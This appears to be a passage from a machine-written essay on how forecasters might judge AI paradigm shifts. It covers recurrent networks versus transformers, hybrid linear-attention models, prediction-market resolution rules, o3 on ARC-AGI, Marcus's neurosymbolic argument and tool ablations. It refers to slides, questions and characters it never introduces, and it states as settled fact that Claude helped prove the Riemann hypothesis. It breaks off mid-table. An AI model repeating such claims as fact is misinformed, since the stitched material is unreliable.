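Whether the move from recurrent networks to transformers was a break depends on the level of comparison. The principle changed at the narrow level, from carrying a summary forward to comparing all positions, but stayed the same at the middle level. Most of the parts already existed, and researchers who knew how to train recurrent networks soon learned to train transformers. By 2020 Google's translation service was using a transformer to read each sentence and a recurrent network to write the translation.

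In 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* presented the transformer as a better way to translate and said that it might work for other tasks. *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, a forecast from the same year, classed new architectures of this general sort as minor, while Alexander's 2026 tree shows the transformer as a landmark, so its classification is still unsettled after nine years. People who want to deny its novelty can also point to earlier designs. The slides describe one by Schmidhuber from 1991 that had the same basic structure of queries, keys and values that transformers use to set how much weight each position gets, although nobody had scaled it up.

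A forecaster in 2012 would have had trouble even asking about the change from recurrent translation systems to the transformer. The leading systems were still phrase-based, so a narrow definition of "current methods" would have described phrase tables and excluded both later approaches. Only someone already thinking about deep networks would have written a definition that could separate the two or group them together.

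### How many shifts in AI?

Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the history of AI into four paradigms:

- Expert systems, which followed rules that people wrote down.
- Machine learning, which found relationships in data that people had prepared.
- Deep learning, which took in images, sound and text with much less preparation.
- "General intelligence", by which Dhar means large pretrained models such as GPT-3 that can do many tasks.

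Dhar treats the transformer as part of deep learning, not as a separate paradigm shift. Dhar's fourth paradigm still uses the deep neural network as its model solution, so the operating principle hasn't changed at the middle level. Dhar counts it as new because it draws on more kinds of knowledge, needs less data preparation and carries over from one task to another. These are mostly changes in what a system can do. If a forecaster defined a new paradigm by such changes, any system that reached AGI might count as one for that reason alone, and the claim that current methods are enough to reach AGI could never come true.

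Dotan and Milli avoid this problem by grouping models according to how they extract patterns from data. Their "model-types" include deep learning, decision trees and support vector machines (a kind of classifier widely used before deep learning). They treat the number of layers and the operations between layers as settings that researchers adjust within a type. By that rule, the transformer and GPT-3 both still count as deep learning.

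For the years 2010 to 2023, Dotan and Milli's rule gives one shift, Dhar's gives two, and Alexander's tree has three landmarks: deep learning, transformers and chatbots tuned on human feedback. All three sources include deep learning. If shifts come at random at a steady rate, one shift in those 13 years implies a 26% chance of another within four years, two imply 46% and three imply 60%. These estimates differ only because the sources count shifts differently, and counts this small can't support precise forecasts.

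### Which answers separate the cases

The table applies the five questions to all seven changes. The AI cases use the middle level, and the last column shows the result of applying the principle.

| Change | Principle | Core components | Links | Know-how | Dimensions | A break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piston engine and propeller to turbojet | Different | Mostly different | Different | Mixed | Same | Yes |
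| Vacuum tube to transistor | Different | Different | Mostly the same | Mostly different | Same | Yes |
| Separate transistors to integrated circuit | Same | Same | Different | Mostly the same | Mostly the same | No |
| Flat to fin-shaped transistor | Same | Mostly the same | Same | Mostly the same | Same | No |
| Hand-built features to deep learning | Different | Different | Different | Mixed | Same | Yes |
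| Phrase-based to neural translation | Different | Different | Different | Mixed | Same | Yes |
| Recurrent network to transformer | Same | Mostly the same | Different | Same | Same | No |

The criteria of principle and core components separate the cases best. The two agree in every row, and a judge could have applied both from a description of the design, before anyone knew whether it would succeed. Their agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the two criteria overlap, and the last row becomes a break at the narrow level.

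The links and the principle give different results in three of the seven rows. The links changed with the integrated circuit and the transformer, although the principle didn't. When designers put transistors into circuits like those they had built with tubes, the principle changed but the links mostly stayed the same. That makes the links a bad general test, although the safety engineer may still care about them most.

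The dimensions of performance hardly separate the cases. New technologies often win by doing better on a measure that buyers or researchers already use, so continuity in these measures is weak evidence that the technology is the same. The importance of each measure often changed, though, as when wartime air forces accepted the jet's high fuel consumption in return for speed.

The know-how criterion depends most on hindsight. In 1939 nobody could have known that Rolls-Royce would carry its skills over successfully. Impact on the field also depends on hindsight, which is why people date deep learning's arrival in computer vision to ImageNet and not to Schmidhuber's earlier wins. A question-writer can still use either criterion, but has to allow several years between the advance and judging the result.

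In all seven cases, a forecaster five years earlier could have written a question with a clear answer by describing what the existing technology did and asking whether its successor still did it. She didn't have to imagine a jet or a transformer. Picking the feature that people would later care about was harder, and in 2007 and 2012 she might well have picked the wrong contest or feature.

### What famous cases leave out

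People remember these changes because the new technology succeeded, and most have a simple story with a clear before and after. That makes breaks look more common than they are. Suppose a field has 100 notable advances, and ten of them change the principle. If historians write about eight of those ten but only five of the other 90, then 8 of the 13 famous advances, or 62%, will be breaks, although the true share is 10%. Four of the seven changes in the table are breaks, but a forecaster shouldn't use that proportion as a base rate.

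The selection also makes sceptics look worse than they were, because we remember the experts who dismissed the turbojet and forget those who correctly dismissed engines that never worked. Anyone who fills in the table today also knows how each case turned out, which may influence which components look "core". A fairer test would give engineers the original design documents for a random sample of attempted advances, without telling them which had succeeded.

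Such a sample would probably contain more mixtures of old and new technology that are hard to classify. From 1941 to 1943 Langley worked on a system in which an ordinary piston engine drove a fan inside a duct, and burning fuel behind the fan produced a jet for take-off and short bursts of speed. It kept the old engine, replaced the propeller and added a new source of thrust. It isn't obvious how to classify this system using the checklist, and nobody needed to after the laboratory cancelled the work in March 1943.

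## When a mixed architecture stops being a transformer

The narrow definition of the current paradigm covers only systems whose core is a transformer. That was easy to check in 2017, because attention did all the mixing of information between words. In several leading open models of 2026, ordinary attention does this mixing in only about a quarter of the layers. Whether those models are still transformers depends largely on how we classify the remaining layers, which can be mathematically described in more than one way.

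### Attention as a running total

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To produce the output for token *t*, it compares that token's query with the key of every token so far and takes a weighted average of the values. Ordinary attention, or softmax attention, gets its weights from exponentials:

*y*ₜ = Σ exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ ÷ Σ exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ᵢ)

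Both sums run over the tokens *i* from 1 to *t*, and *q* · *k* means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Real models also rescale *q* · *k* before taking the exponential. The layer has to keep every earlier key and value because it can't compute the weights until it has the new query.

Linear attention avoids this. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a measure of similarity that splits into one part for the query and one for the key. In the simplest version, the weight is just *q* · *k*:

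*y*ₜ = Σ (*q*ₜ · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

The layer can now do the multiplications in a different order. It adds up the products of values and keys as the tokens arrive, in a grid of numbers *S*, and applies the query at the end:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ, and then *y*ₜ = *S*ₜ*q*ₜ

Here *vk*ᵀ is the grid that results from multiplying each entry of *v* by each entry of *k*. Suppose the first token has key (1, 0) and value (3, 1), and the second has key (1, 1), value (0, 2) and query (2, 1). The output for the second token comes out the same both ways:

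- **As a weighted sum.** The weights are 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 and 2×1 + 1×1 = 3. The output is 2×(3, 1) + 3×(0, 2) = (6, 8).
- **As a running state.** After the first token, the rows of *S* are (3, 0) and (1, 0). The second token adds (0, 0) and (2, 2), which makes them (3, 0) and (3, 2). Applying the query gives 3×2 + 0×1 = 6 and 3×2 + 2×1 = 8, so the output is again (6, 8).

The first calculation looks like attention, and the second is a recurrent network. Katharopoulos and colleagues argued that any transformer layer that uses only the current and earlier tokens can be written as a recurrent network, in theory even one with softmax attention. But the softmax version would need an infinitely large running state, so nobody can build it that way. Softmax attention is also a different function from the one in the example, where it would give about (0.81, 1.73).

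### State-space layers

State-space layers have a separate origin, in the mathematics of systems that change over time. They carry a hidden state *h* from one token to the next:

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ, and then *y*ₜ = *C*ₜᵀ*h*ₜ

*A* controls how much of the old state is kept, *B* controls how the new input *x* is added to it, and *C* controls how the layer computes its output from the result. In Mamba, a design from 2023, all three can vary with the input.

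Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, proved that these layers overlap with attention. If *A*ₜ just multiplies the whole state by a single number *a*ₜ, the output is:

*y*ₜ = Σ (*a*ₜ × … × *a*ᵢ₊₁)(*C*ₜ · *B*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ

This is linear attention with *C* as the query, *B* as the key and *x* as the value, except that older tokens fade. If every *a* is 1, nothing fades and it is identical to linear attention. If *a*₂ is 0.5 in the example, the first token's weight falls from 2 to 1 and the output becomes (3, 7), whether we calculate it as a weighted sum or a running state.

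Dao and Gu call this state-space duality. It doesn't cover softmax attention, and it covers only some state-space layers. The original Mamba, for example, falls outside this simple case because it lets different parts of the state fade at different rates. But where the duality applies, "linear attention" and "state-space layer" are two names for the same function, so a rule that counts one as attention and excludes the other distinguishes them only by name.

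### The hybrids in use

Developers mix the two kinds of layer to save memory and computation without losing exact recall. Qwen3-Next, a 2025 model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 48 layers in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one full-attention layer. Each full-attention layer stores 1,024 numbers for every token it has read. Each Gated DeltaNet layer stores a fixed 524,288 numbers, so a full-attention layer stores more after 512 tokens.

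Gated DeltaNet extends linear attention by letting the old state fade and by looking up what is already stored under a key, then writing only the correction. If the values 3 and then 5 arrive under the same key, simple linear attention returns 8 for the matching query, while Gated DeltaNet returns 5 with no fading and full write strength.

Other developers use different proportions and different layers:

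| Model | Developer and year | Full-attention layers | The other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | AI21 Labs, 2024 | 1 in 8 | Mamba |
| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax, 2025 | 1 in 8 | Lightning attention, a form of linear attention |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba, 2025 | 12 of 48 | Gated DeltaNet |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI, 2025 | 7 of 27 | Kimi Delta Attention |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, 2026 | 24 of 93 | Kimi Delta Attention |
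| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba, 2026 | 12 of 48, later made sparse | Gated DeltaNet |

The count for Kimi Linear comes from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), and the count for Kimi K3 comes from the developer's model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the most common share of full attention in 2026 at about a quarter.

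Replacing some full-attention layers doesn't seem to make these models less capable. Qwen's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares three versions of a 28-layer model trained on the same amount of text. The version with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9% on nine benchmarks, while the version with Gated DeltaNet in three layers out of four averaged 53.8% and scored higher on eight of the nine. In *Kimi Linear* (2025), Zhang, Lin and colleagues also reported that their hybrid beat full attention under an identical training recipe, and called it a "drop-in replacement". Both teams were testing their own designs, but both then used them in larger models.

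Full-attention layers are a minority in these models, but they still matter because a fixed-size state can't keep an exact record of everything in a long document. The Qwen team found them particularly important for long contexts, and developers haven't found it easy to do without them.

### Two rules from prediction markets

Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet on questions that other users write, have had to decide what counts as a transformer. *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, a question by the forecaster Matthew Barnett, asks whether that model will have a "transformer-like architecture". His core components are an encoder or decoder with multi-head self-attention, feed-forward networks and positional encoding (information about each token's place in the sequence). He also lists permitted changes, including approximations to attention, state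 layers, and recurrent or convolutional layers alongside self-attention. The two lists correspond to Lakatos's core and belt.

Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* treats a hybrid as a transformer only if attention does more than half of the mixing between tokens, measured by the number of parameters in the relevant layers. Linear attention counts as attention, but recurrence, convolution and state-space operations don't.

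The two rules agree about a model that uses softmax attention throughout, but they can disagree about hybrids. A model like Qwen3-Next has 48 layers, of which 12 use full attention and 36 are a gated linear kind. Under the majority rule, it passes easily, at 100% attention, if the 36 layers count as linear attention, and clearly fails, at 25%, if they count as recurrent or state-space layers. Under Barnett's rule it is a transformer either way, because it has self-attention and he permits all the other layers.

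The majority rule can give strange results. Jamba and MiniMax-01 both have one full-attention layer in eight, but Jamba fails with a score of about 12% because its other layers are Mamba, which the rule excludes by name, while MiniMax-01 passes with 100% because its other layers are linear attention, which the rule counts.

Experts disagree on what to call the gated layers. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* classes Gated DeltaNet as linear attention, while *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) calls it a recurrent mixer. NVIDIA (2026) lists Kimi K3's architecture simply as "Transformer", although 69 of its 93 layers are gated.

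The mathematics doesn't settle the question either. Gated DeltaNet has queries, keys and values, like attention, but its update also fits the general state-space formula. Dao and Gu's simple case doesn't cover it, because its *A* in that formula is a matrix rather than a single number. Kimi Delta Attention has "attention" in its name, but Zhang and colleagues build it on diagonal-plus-low-rank matrices. S4, the first structured state-space model, used the same type of matrix, and the majority rule excludes S4.

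The majority rule classifies ambiguous cases by how the developers market the model. That doesn't help with Kimi K3, because Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), names the model's parts but calls it neither a transformer nor an alternative to one.

The choice of name could easily matter more to a trader than any fact about AGI. Suppose she gives a 15% chance that the first AGI will use mostly softmax attention, 70% that it will be a hybrid like Qwen3-Next, and 15% that it will be something else. Her probability of "yes" is then 85% if the market's creator counts the gated layers as attention, and 15% if not. The market stood at 44% in February 2026, which would be a fair price given her beliefs if there were a 41% chance that the creator would count them.

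Barnett's rule mostly avoids this problem, but it sets no minimum number of attention layers, so a model with one attention layer and 47 recurrent ones would arguably still qualify. The rule could also exclude a model for a reason few people would care about. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, the full-attention layers of Kimi K3 have no positional encoding, which Barnett lists as a core component. He allows variations in it but doesn't mention leaving it out. Dao and Gu regard the fading of older tokens as a replacement for positional encoding, so on their view the model could still count as a transformer under his rule.

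### Layers, parameters and computation

Even if everyone agrees that only the 12 full-attention layers count as attention, attention's share of the model still depends on the unit of measurement. The table uses the published dimensions of Qwen3-Next and counts only the parts of each layer that mix tokens. "Computation" is the number of multiplications needed to produce one more token, including those that create the queries, keys and values.

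| What we count | Share for the 12 full-attention layers |
|---|---|
| Layers | 25% |
| Parameters | 21% |
| Computation after 1,000 tokens | 25% |
| Computation after 10,000 tokens | 50% |
| Computation after 100,000 tokens | 89% |

Full attention's share of the mixing parameters is below 25% because a Gated DeltaNet layer uses about 34 million parameters for mixing, while a full-attention layer uses about 27 million. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* also found that the gated layer has more parameters at its default settings. If "the relevant layers" in the majority rule means whole layers, including the feed-forward parts that treat each token separately, the share goes back to 25%. Those parts are so large, and so similar from layer to layer, that the difference in mixing parameters has little effect on the share.

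Under a majority test based on computation, the model would fail when answering a short question and pass when processing a book. This is because a full-attention layer does more work per token as the text gets longer, while a gated layer does the same amount for every token. The result changes at about 10,000 tokens, or at about 770 without counting the work of creating the queries, keys and values. A rule based on computation therefore has to specify the length of the text and which operations count.

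None of these units measures how much the model depends on attention. Engineers could measure this by removing each kind of layer in turn, retraining the model and comparing how much ability it loses each time. That measure is closer to what most people mean by a "primary mechanism", but outsiders usually can't run the experiment, and the result would vary with the task.

### Brumby's cheap conversion

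In October 2025 a small company, Manifest AI, released Brumby-14B. The company started with Qwen3-14B, a trained transformer, replaced every attention layer with a method called power retention, and trained the result a little further. It put the cost at $4,000, which excludes what Alibaba spent on the original model that supplied most of Brumby's weights.

Power retention raises *q* · *k* to a power instead of taking an exponential. In the two-token example, squaring would turn the weights 2 and 3 into 4 and 9. Unlike the exponential, a power can be split into finite parts for the query and the key, so the layer can keep a running state of fixed size. Manifest called Brumby "attention-free", but power retention also fits the description of linear attention. Under the majority rule, Brumby is therefore either 0% or 100% attention, depending on which description is used. Under Barnett's rule,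 the answer depends on whether power retention approximates attention closely enough.

Manifold's market *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters in the Top General AI by 2030* has a stricter rule. It excludes any system distilled from a language model into a non-transformer design. Distilling usually means training one model to imitate another, but Manifest kept the old weights and retrained them, so a trader could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply.

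Brumby is also a hard case for anyone who judges by know-how. Its builders changed every layer that mixes tokens, but they kept most of what the transformer had learned and spent very little on the switch. The change was large at the narrow level of components but small when judged by how much skill and investment carried over. A forecaster who wants to know whether a new architecture would make today's models worthless should give more weight to what carried over, although a cheap conversion at 14 billion parameters doesn't prove that the largest models would convert as easily.

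### When no single step is a break

Engineers can also replace a transformer a few parts at a time. A developer might start with a model that has 48 full-attention layers and convert four of them to recurrent ones in each new generation. The thirteenth model would have no attention layers, even though each model shared 44 of its 48 mixing layers with the one before, and nobody who compared only consecutive models would announce a new architecture.

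The Qwen models have changed in a similar way, but in larger steps. Qwen3 used full attention in every layer, and Qwen3-Next kept it in a quarter of them. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8 kept this hybrid design, and describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as an early preview of Qwen4. Late in that model's pretraining, the team also replaced the remaining full attention with sparse attention. A small indexer scores blocks of earlier tokens, and the layer applies softmax attention only to the best-scoring blocks. With a million tokens of context, this part of the calculation ran 7.6 times faster when reading input and 4.9 times faster when generating output.

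So on long texts, no layer of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next applies attention to every earlier token, unlike the layers of Qwen3. The team also widened the connections between layers and added a 51-billion-parameter table of short token sequences. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes the same trend in Kimi K3, where Moonshot replaced many components with more efficient versions. Moonshot also added a new use of attention, which lets K3's layers choose among the outputs of earlier layers. The majority rule doesn't count this use, because it covers only mixing between tokens.

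If every design descended from a transformer counted as a transformer, the class would never end, because every design has ancestors. A trader on Manifold questioned this rule by asking whether transformers themselves should count as "key/value-network-based", or as "ResNet-based" after the image networks whose skip connections they adopted.

### A threshold, a grade or a reference model

A threshold gives a yes or no, but it works badly if real models cluster near it. If a rule required more than a quarter of the layers to use full attention, Kimi K3 would pass with 24 out of 93, or 25.8%, while Qwen3-Next would fail with exactly 25%. Kimi K3 repeats nearly the same pattern but has one more attention layer at the end. A threshold of half is safer for models like these, as long as the rule also specifies how to classify the gated layers. In the imaginary chain of 13 models, a single step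 would still cross that threshold, and the engineers might consider that step minor.

A graded answer avoids a sharp cutoff between "yes" and "no". The question could resolve at 25% for Qwen3-Next and at 75% for Lantern, which has more attention than any of the hybrids in the table. But Karim and Ruth forecast the chance of a "yes", not the expected share of attention, so they would need to make new forecasts. If their old ones were kept and the first system to pass resembled Qwen3-Next, Karim's 20% would get an almost perfect Brier score of (0.2 − 0.25)², or 0.0025, and Ruth's 80% would get 0.30. Grading also doesn't solve the naming problem, because Qwen3-Next could still score 25% or 100% depending on which layers are called attention.

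Comparing later systems with a fixed reference model is the best way to handle gradual replacement. A question-writer can choose a model with a published design, such as Kimi K3, and list the features that a later system must share with it. The same test then applies to the second model in the chain and the thirteenth. But the result depends heavily on the reference. A forecaster who picked the original transformer would already have to call K3 something new, while one who picked K3 would treat its hybrid design as the starting point.

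The list should describe what a layer does and avoid names like "attention" and "state-space". One useful test is whether the layer needs a memory that grows with every token it reads. Softmax attention does, even in its sparse form, because it must keep all the earlier tokens to choose among them. Linear attention, Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and power retention don't. Dao and Gu's duality doesn't change the result, because two descriptions of the same function need the same minimum amount of memory. In Qwen3-Next, 12 of the 48 layers need a growing memory, compared with all of Qwen3's layers and none of Brumby's.

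The test gives an odd result for models that use softmax attention over only a short window, such as the last 128 tokens. It counts this as fixed memory, although it is clearly attention. The test also requires facts that developers may keep secret. Alibaba hadn't disclosed the attention layout of its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, when it previewed the model in July 2026. The public wager between the researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle over whether "transformer-like" models will still lead in 2027 could have the same problem.

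For some purposes, the question-writer can leave out the architecture. LeCun objects to language models that learn mainly from text, and his objection would still apply if three quarters of their layers were recurrent. Someone judging that dispute could keep the part of the narrow definition about pretraining on text and drop the word "transformer". Someone extrapolating a trend can also treat the hybrids as an efficiency gain, as Moonshot did when it credited K3's architecture and training changes with making scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model. But an investor in chips designed for softmax attention would want to know how many softmax attention layers are left.

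## Judging systems that add reasoning, search and tools to a language model

A developer can change a system a great deal without altering the network's layers, by training the network in a new way or putting new software around it. Counting layers won't reveal either kind of change, so judging these systems requires other tests.

### o3 and guided search

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. AI researcher François Chollet designed the puzzles to measure how well a system adapts to tasks it has never seen. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles, and 87.5% with about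 172 times the computation.

Chollet thought o3 was a break with the earlier GPT models. He believed those models stored a huge number of small programs and retrieved whichever one fit the prompt, but couldn't combine them into a new one, as o3 could. He admitted that he could only speculate about the details, but o3 appeared to search through possible chains of thought while working on a puzzle, with a second model judging which were promising. This was perhaps similar to how the game-playing program AlphaZero searches through possible moves. He concluded that "architecture is everything" and that scaling up the methods of 2019 to 2023 would not have been enough.

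Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, posted a simpler account on X the day o3 was announced. He said that o1, the previous model, was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up that training. On this account, o3 needs no separate search program, because its training led it to write one long text that includes attempts, corrections and returns to earlier steps.

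The published figures fit McAleese's account at least as well as Chollet's. In the cheaper run, o3 made six attempts at each of the 100 puzzles and produced 33.5 million tokens, or about 56,000 per attempt. In the expensive run, it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and produced 5.7 billion tokens, again about 56,000 per attempt. So the extra computation went into more attempts, not longer ones. Choosing among the 1,024 answers to each puzzle could take only a few lines of ordinary code that picks the most common one. The figures don't show what happened within each attempt.

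More evidence came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its reasoning model, R1. Its researchers had tried a tree search like AlphaZero's without success, but R1 learned to check and revise its own work through reinforcement learning. This shows that a language model can learn behaviour that looks like search, though it doesn't prove that o3 worked the same way.

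One useful test is whether the added part is learned or hand-written. If o3 learned to search, it is a language model with a new kind of tuning and falls within even the narrow definition of the current paradigm. If engineers wrote a tree search around it, a judge using the narrow definition would have to determine how much of o3's ability came from that search. Google DeepMind's definition includes o3 either way, because that definition covers search as well as learning.

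Chollet's claim about sufficiency holds up better than his guess about the mechanism. Nobody got these results by making GPT-4 bigger. *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* considered it safe to assume that o3 wasn't orders of magnitude larger than its predecessors. A 2023 forecast that larger pretraining runs alone would solve ARC-AGI-1 was therefore wrong, though a transformer language model may well have solved it.

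The score is weak evidence of a new method. By the time of the o3 test, a large collection of low-compute programs from a public contest could together score 81% on one of ARC's private sets. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was not the version tested in December. A question-writer using a result like this should specify which version counts and what training data it may use.

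### Marcus's case for a new paradigm

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, joins a Claude model to software that lets the model read and edit files and run commands. After its source code leaked, Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026) drew attention to a 3,167-line component at its centre. Marcus described the component as largely a mass of if-then rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a loop that follows fixed instructions. AI researchers wrote programs this way before neural networks took over, so he called Claude Code neurosymbolic. He thought this explained its success better than scaling did, and concluded that "the paradigm has changed."

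The history behind his argument strengthens it. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus wanted researchers to keep deep learning as one tool among many and combine it with symbolic systems that were better at inference and abstraction. Some of the field's leaders ridiculed that idea. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared such hybrids in 2018 to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Hinton said that recent progress had come from data, "not from people putting programs inside".

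In 2023 OpenAI gave its language models a code interpreter, which runs Python programs that the models write. The interpreter is a program that people wrote and put inside the system. Chollet agrees that a language model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic, and says the same of AlphaGo. The leading companies therefore adopted something that Marcus had recommended in 2018 and Hinton had dismissed. In May Marcus (2026) called the companies' use of such software "absolute vindication", and on this point he has a good case.

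Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes experiments at Tufts University on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces without ever putting a larger one on a smaller one. A system that combined neural networks with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, while the best purely neural robotics model managed 34%. On a four-block version that was new to both kinds of system, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models always failed. The hybrid also used almost a hundred times less energy. But its designers had built it for this kind of task, as Marcus acknowledges, so the results are better evidence about puzzles with known rules than about general ability.

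The usual reply to Marcus is that believers in language models never ruled out ordinary software. This reply works for many recent forecasts. Google DeepMind's definition explicitly includes tools and scaffolds, and anyone forecasting since 2023 should have known that models could run code. The reply defends Hinton's 2018 position less well.

A second reply is that "neurosymbolic" covers too much if any hand-written code qualifies a system. Marcus calls GPT-2 a pure language model, but even GPT-2 relied on hand-written code to split text into tokens and to choose the next token from the network's probabilities. He presumably means that the rules must contribute something important. In that case, counting lines and branches isn't enough, because a long file of rules could be essential to a reliable product and still contribute little to the quality of the code the model writes.

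Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and LeCun both doubt that hybrids are the right direction. Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods which exploit growing computation, through search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. According to Scientific American, he has since said that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake", and LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning.

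An if-then rule inside a network interferes with gradient descent, because a slight change to a weight usually does not change the rule's output and occasionally changes it abruptly. Claude Code avoids this problem because its rules sit outside the network. Developers can reward a model for finishing a task without calculating gradients through the software it used.

Sutton's objection also applies more easily to some hand-written software than to other hand-written software. People wrote the Python interpreter, but it doesn't contain instructions for solving the user's problem, and the model still has to write a suitable program. A rule such as "if this kind of test fails, try this repair" would build in the kind of knowledge that Sutton distrusts. A judge should therefore consider both who wrote a part of the system and what that part contributes to solving the task.

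Marcus doesn't think attaching a code interpreter to a language model will necessarily lead to AGI. He wants the parts to work together much more closely, and thinks it may be a mistake to keep the language model at the core. But suppose a Claude model with Python and a large scaffold does become AGI. Marcus could say that AGI needed symbols, and a forecaster from December 2026 could say that the methods of that time were enough. Both would be right, because those methods already included neurosymbolic systems.

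### Removing the tool

Running the same system on the same tasks with and without a tool directly measures what the tool contributes. xAI reported such a comparison when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with Python and web search. Marcus called xAI's chart one of the most vindicating things he had ever seen.

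Without its tools, Grok 4 scored 13.2 points lower, a drop of about a third. Without the model, the score would presumably have been zero, since Python and a search engine can't read an exam question on their own. By this measure, the tools seem responsible for about a third of the score and the model for all of it. The shares add up to more than 100% because part of the score required both.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit by averaging over the orders in which the parts could have been added:

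| Order | Credit to the model | Credit to the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, then tools | 25.4 points | 13.2 points |
| Tools first, then model | 38.6 points | 0 points |
| **Average** | **32.0 points** | **6.6 points** |

The model gets 83% of the credit. As a way to put a number on the word "most" in the middle definition, this calculation has a flaw: it can never give more than half the credit to a tool that scores nothing by itself. Even if the model had scored 0% without tools, the model and the tools would each have received 19.3 points. A forecaster who adopted this rule would be deciding in advance that no tool of this kind could take a system out of the paradigm.

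A simpler and better rule is to remove the part and check whether the system still passes the test in the forecast. Grok 4 needed its tools if the forecast was about a score of 30%, but not if it was about 20%. This rule makes the answer depend on the level of ability people were arguing about, as it should.

Even simply removing part of a system can give misleading results. Web search gives a model access to what other people know, while Python gives it symbolic reasoning, so an experimenter should remove them separately. A model that learned to depend on tools may also do worse without them than a similar model that never had them. Ideally, developers would retrain the system without the removed part, but few outsiders can pay for that.

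A system's need for a tool can also disappear as models improve, so a conclusion that language models need one can be out of date within a year. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems that relied on formal languages and symbolic software. The next year, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard "devoid of any external aids", according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*

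Marcus credits Claude Code's success to its symbolic software and not to scaling. To test this, someone would need a slightly larger experiment that runs an older and a newer model, each with simple and elaborate software. Suppose the older model solves 30% of a set of coding tasks with simple software and 40% with elaborate software, while the newer one solves 60% and 72%. The elaborate software would then add 10 to 12 percentage points and the newer model 30 to 32, so Marcus would be mostly wrong. If the software added 30 to 32 points and the model 10 to 12, he would be mostly right. The leaked code doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

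### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The result is a good test of the rival definitions because a language model, a mathematician and symbolic software all contributed to it.

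Alpöge supplied much of the direction. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he was trying to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and guided Claude to a setting where they might both work. Claude then "far outpaced" him. For example, it suggested repeating one of the central constructions about √*X* times for a sum of length *X*. Claude also did much of the formal writing. It had done formal work on a similar scale in September, when it took 11 days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026).

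Lean checked the result using a small program called the kernel, which must accept every step. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that people also run independently written checkers, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day, confirming that the code compiled, that several checkers accepted it, and that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. People had written that statement before the proof existed (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof relied on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. He used Claude Code to run his checks, but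 the checkers produced the results.

The ideas about prime numbers did not come from the kernel, but Lean includes automated tactics and logic solvers, which a contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) argues are products of classical symbolic AI. Mathlib also contains much number theory that people had already formalised. Claude with Lean is therefore neurosymbolic in Marcus and Chollet's sense.

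| Definition of the paradigm | Does Claude with Lean belong? | Why |
|---|---|---|
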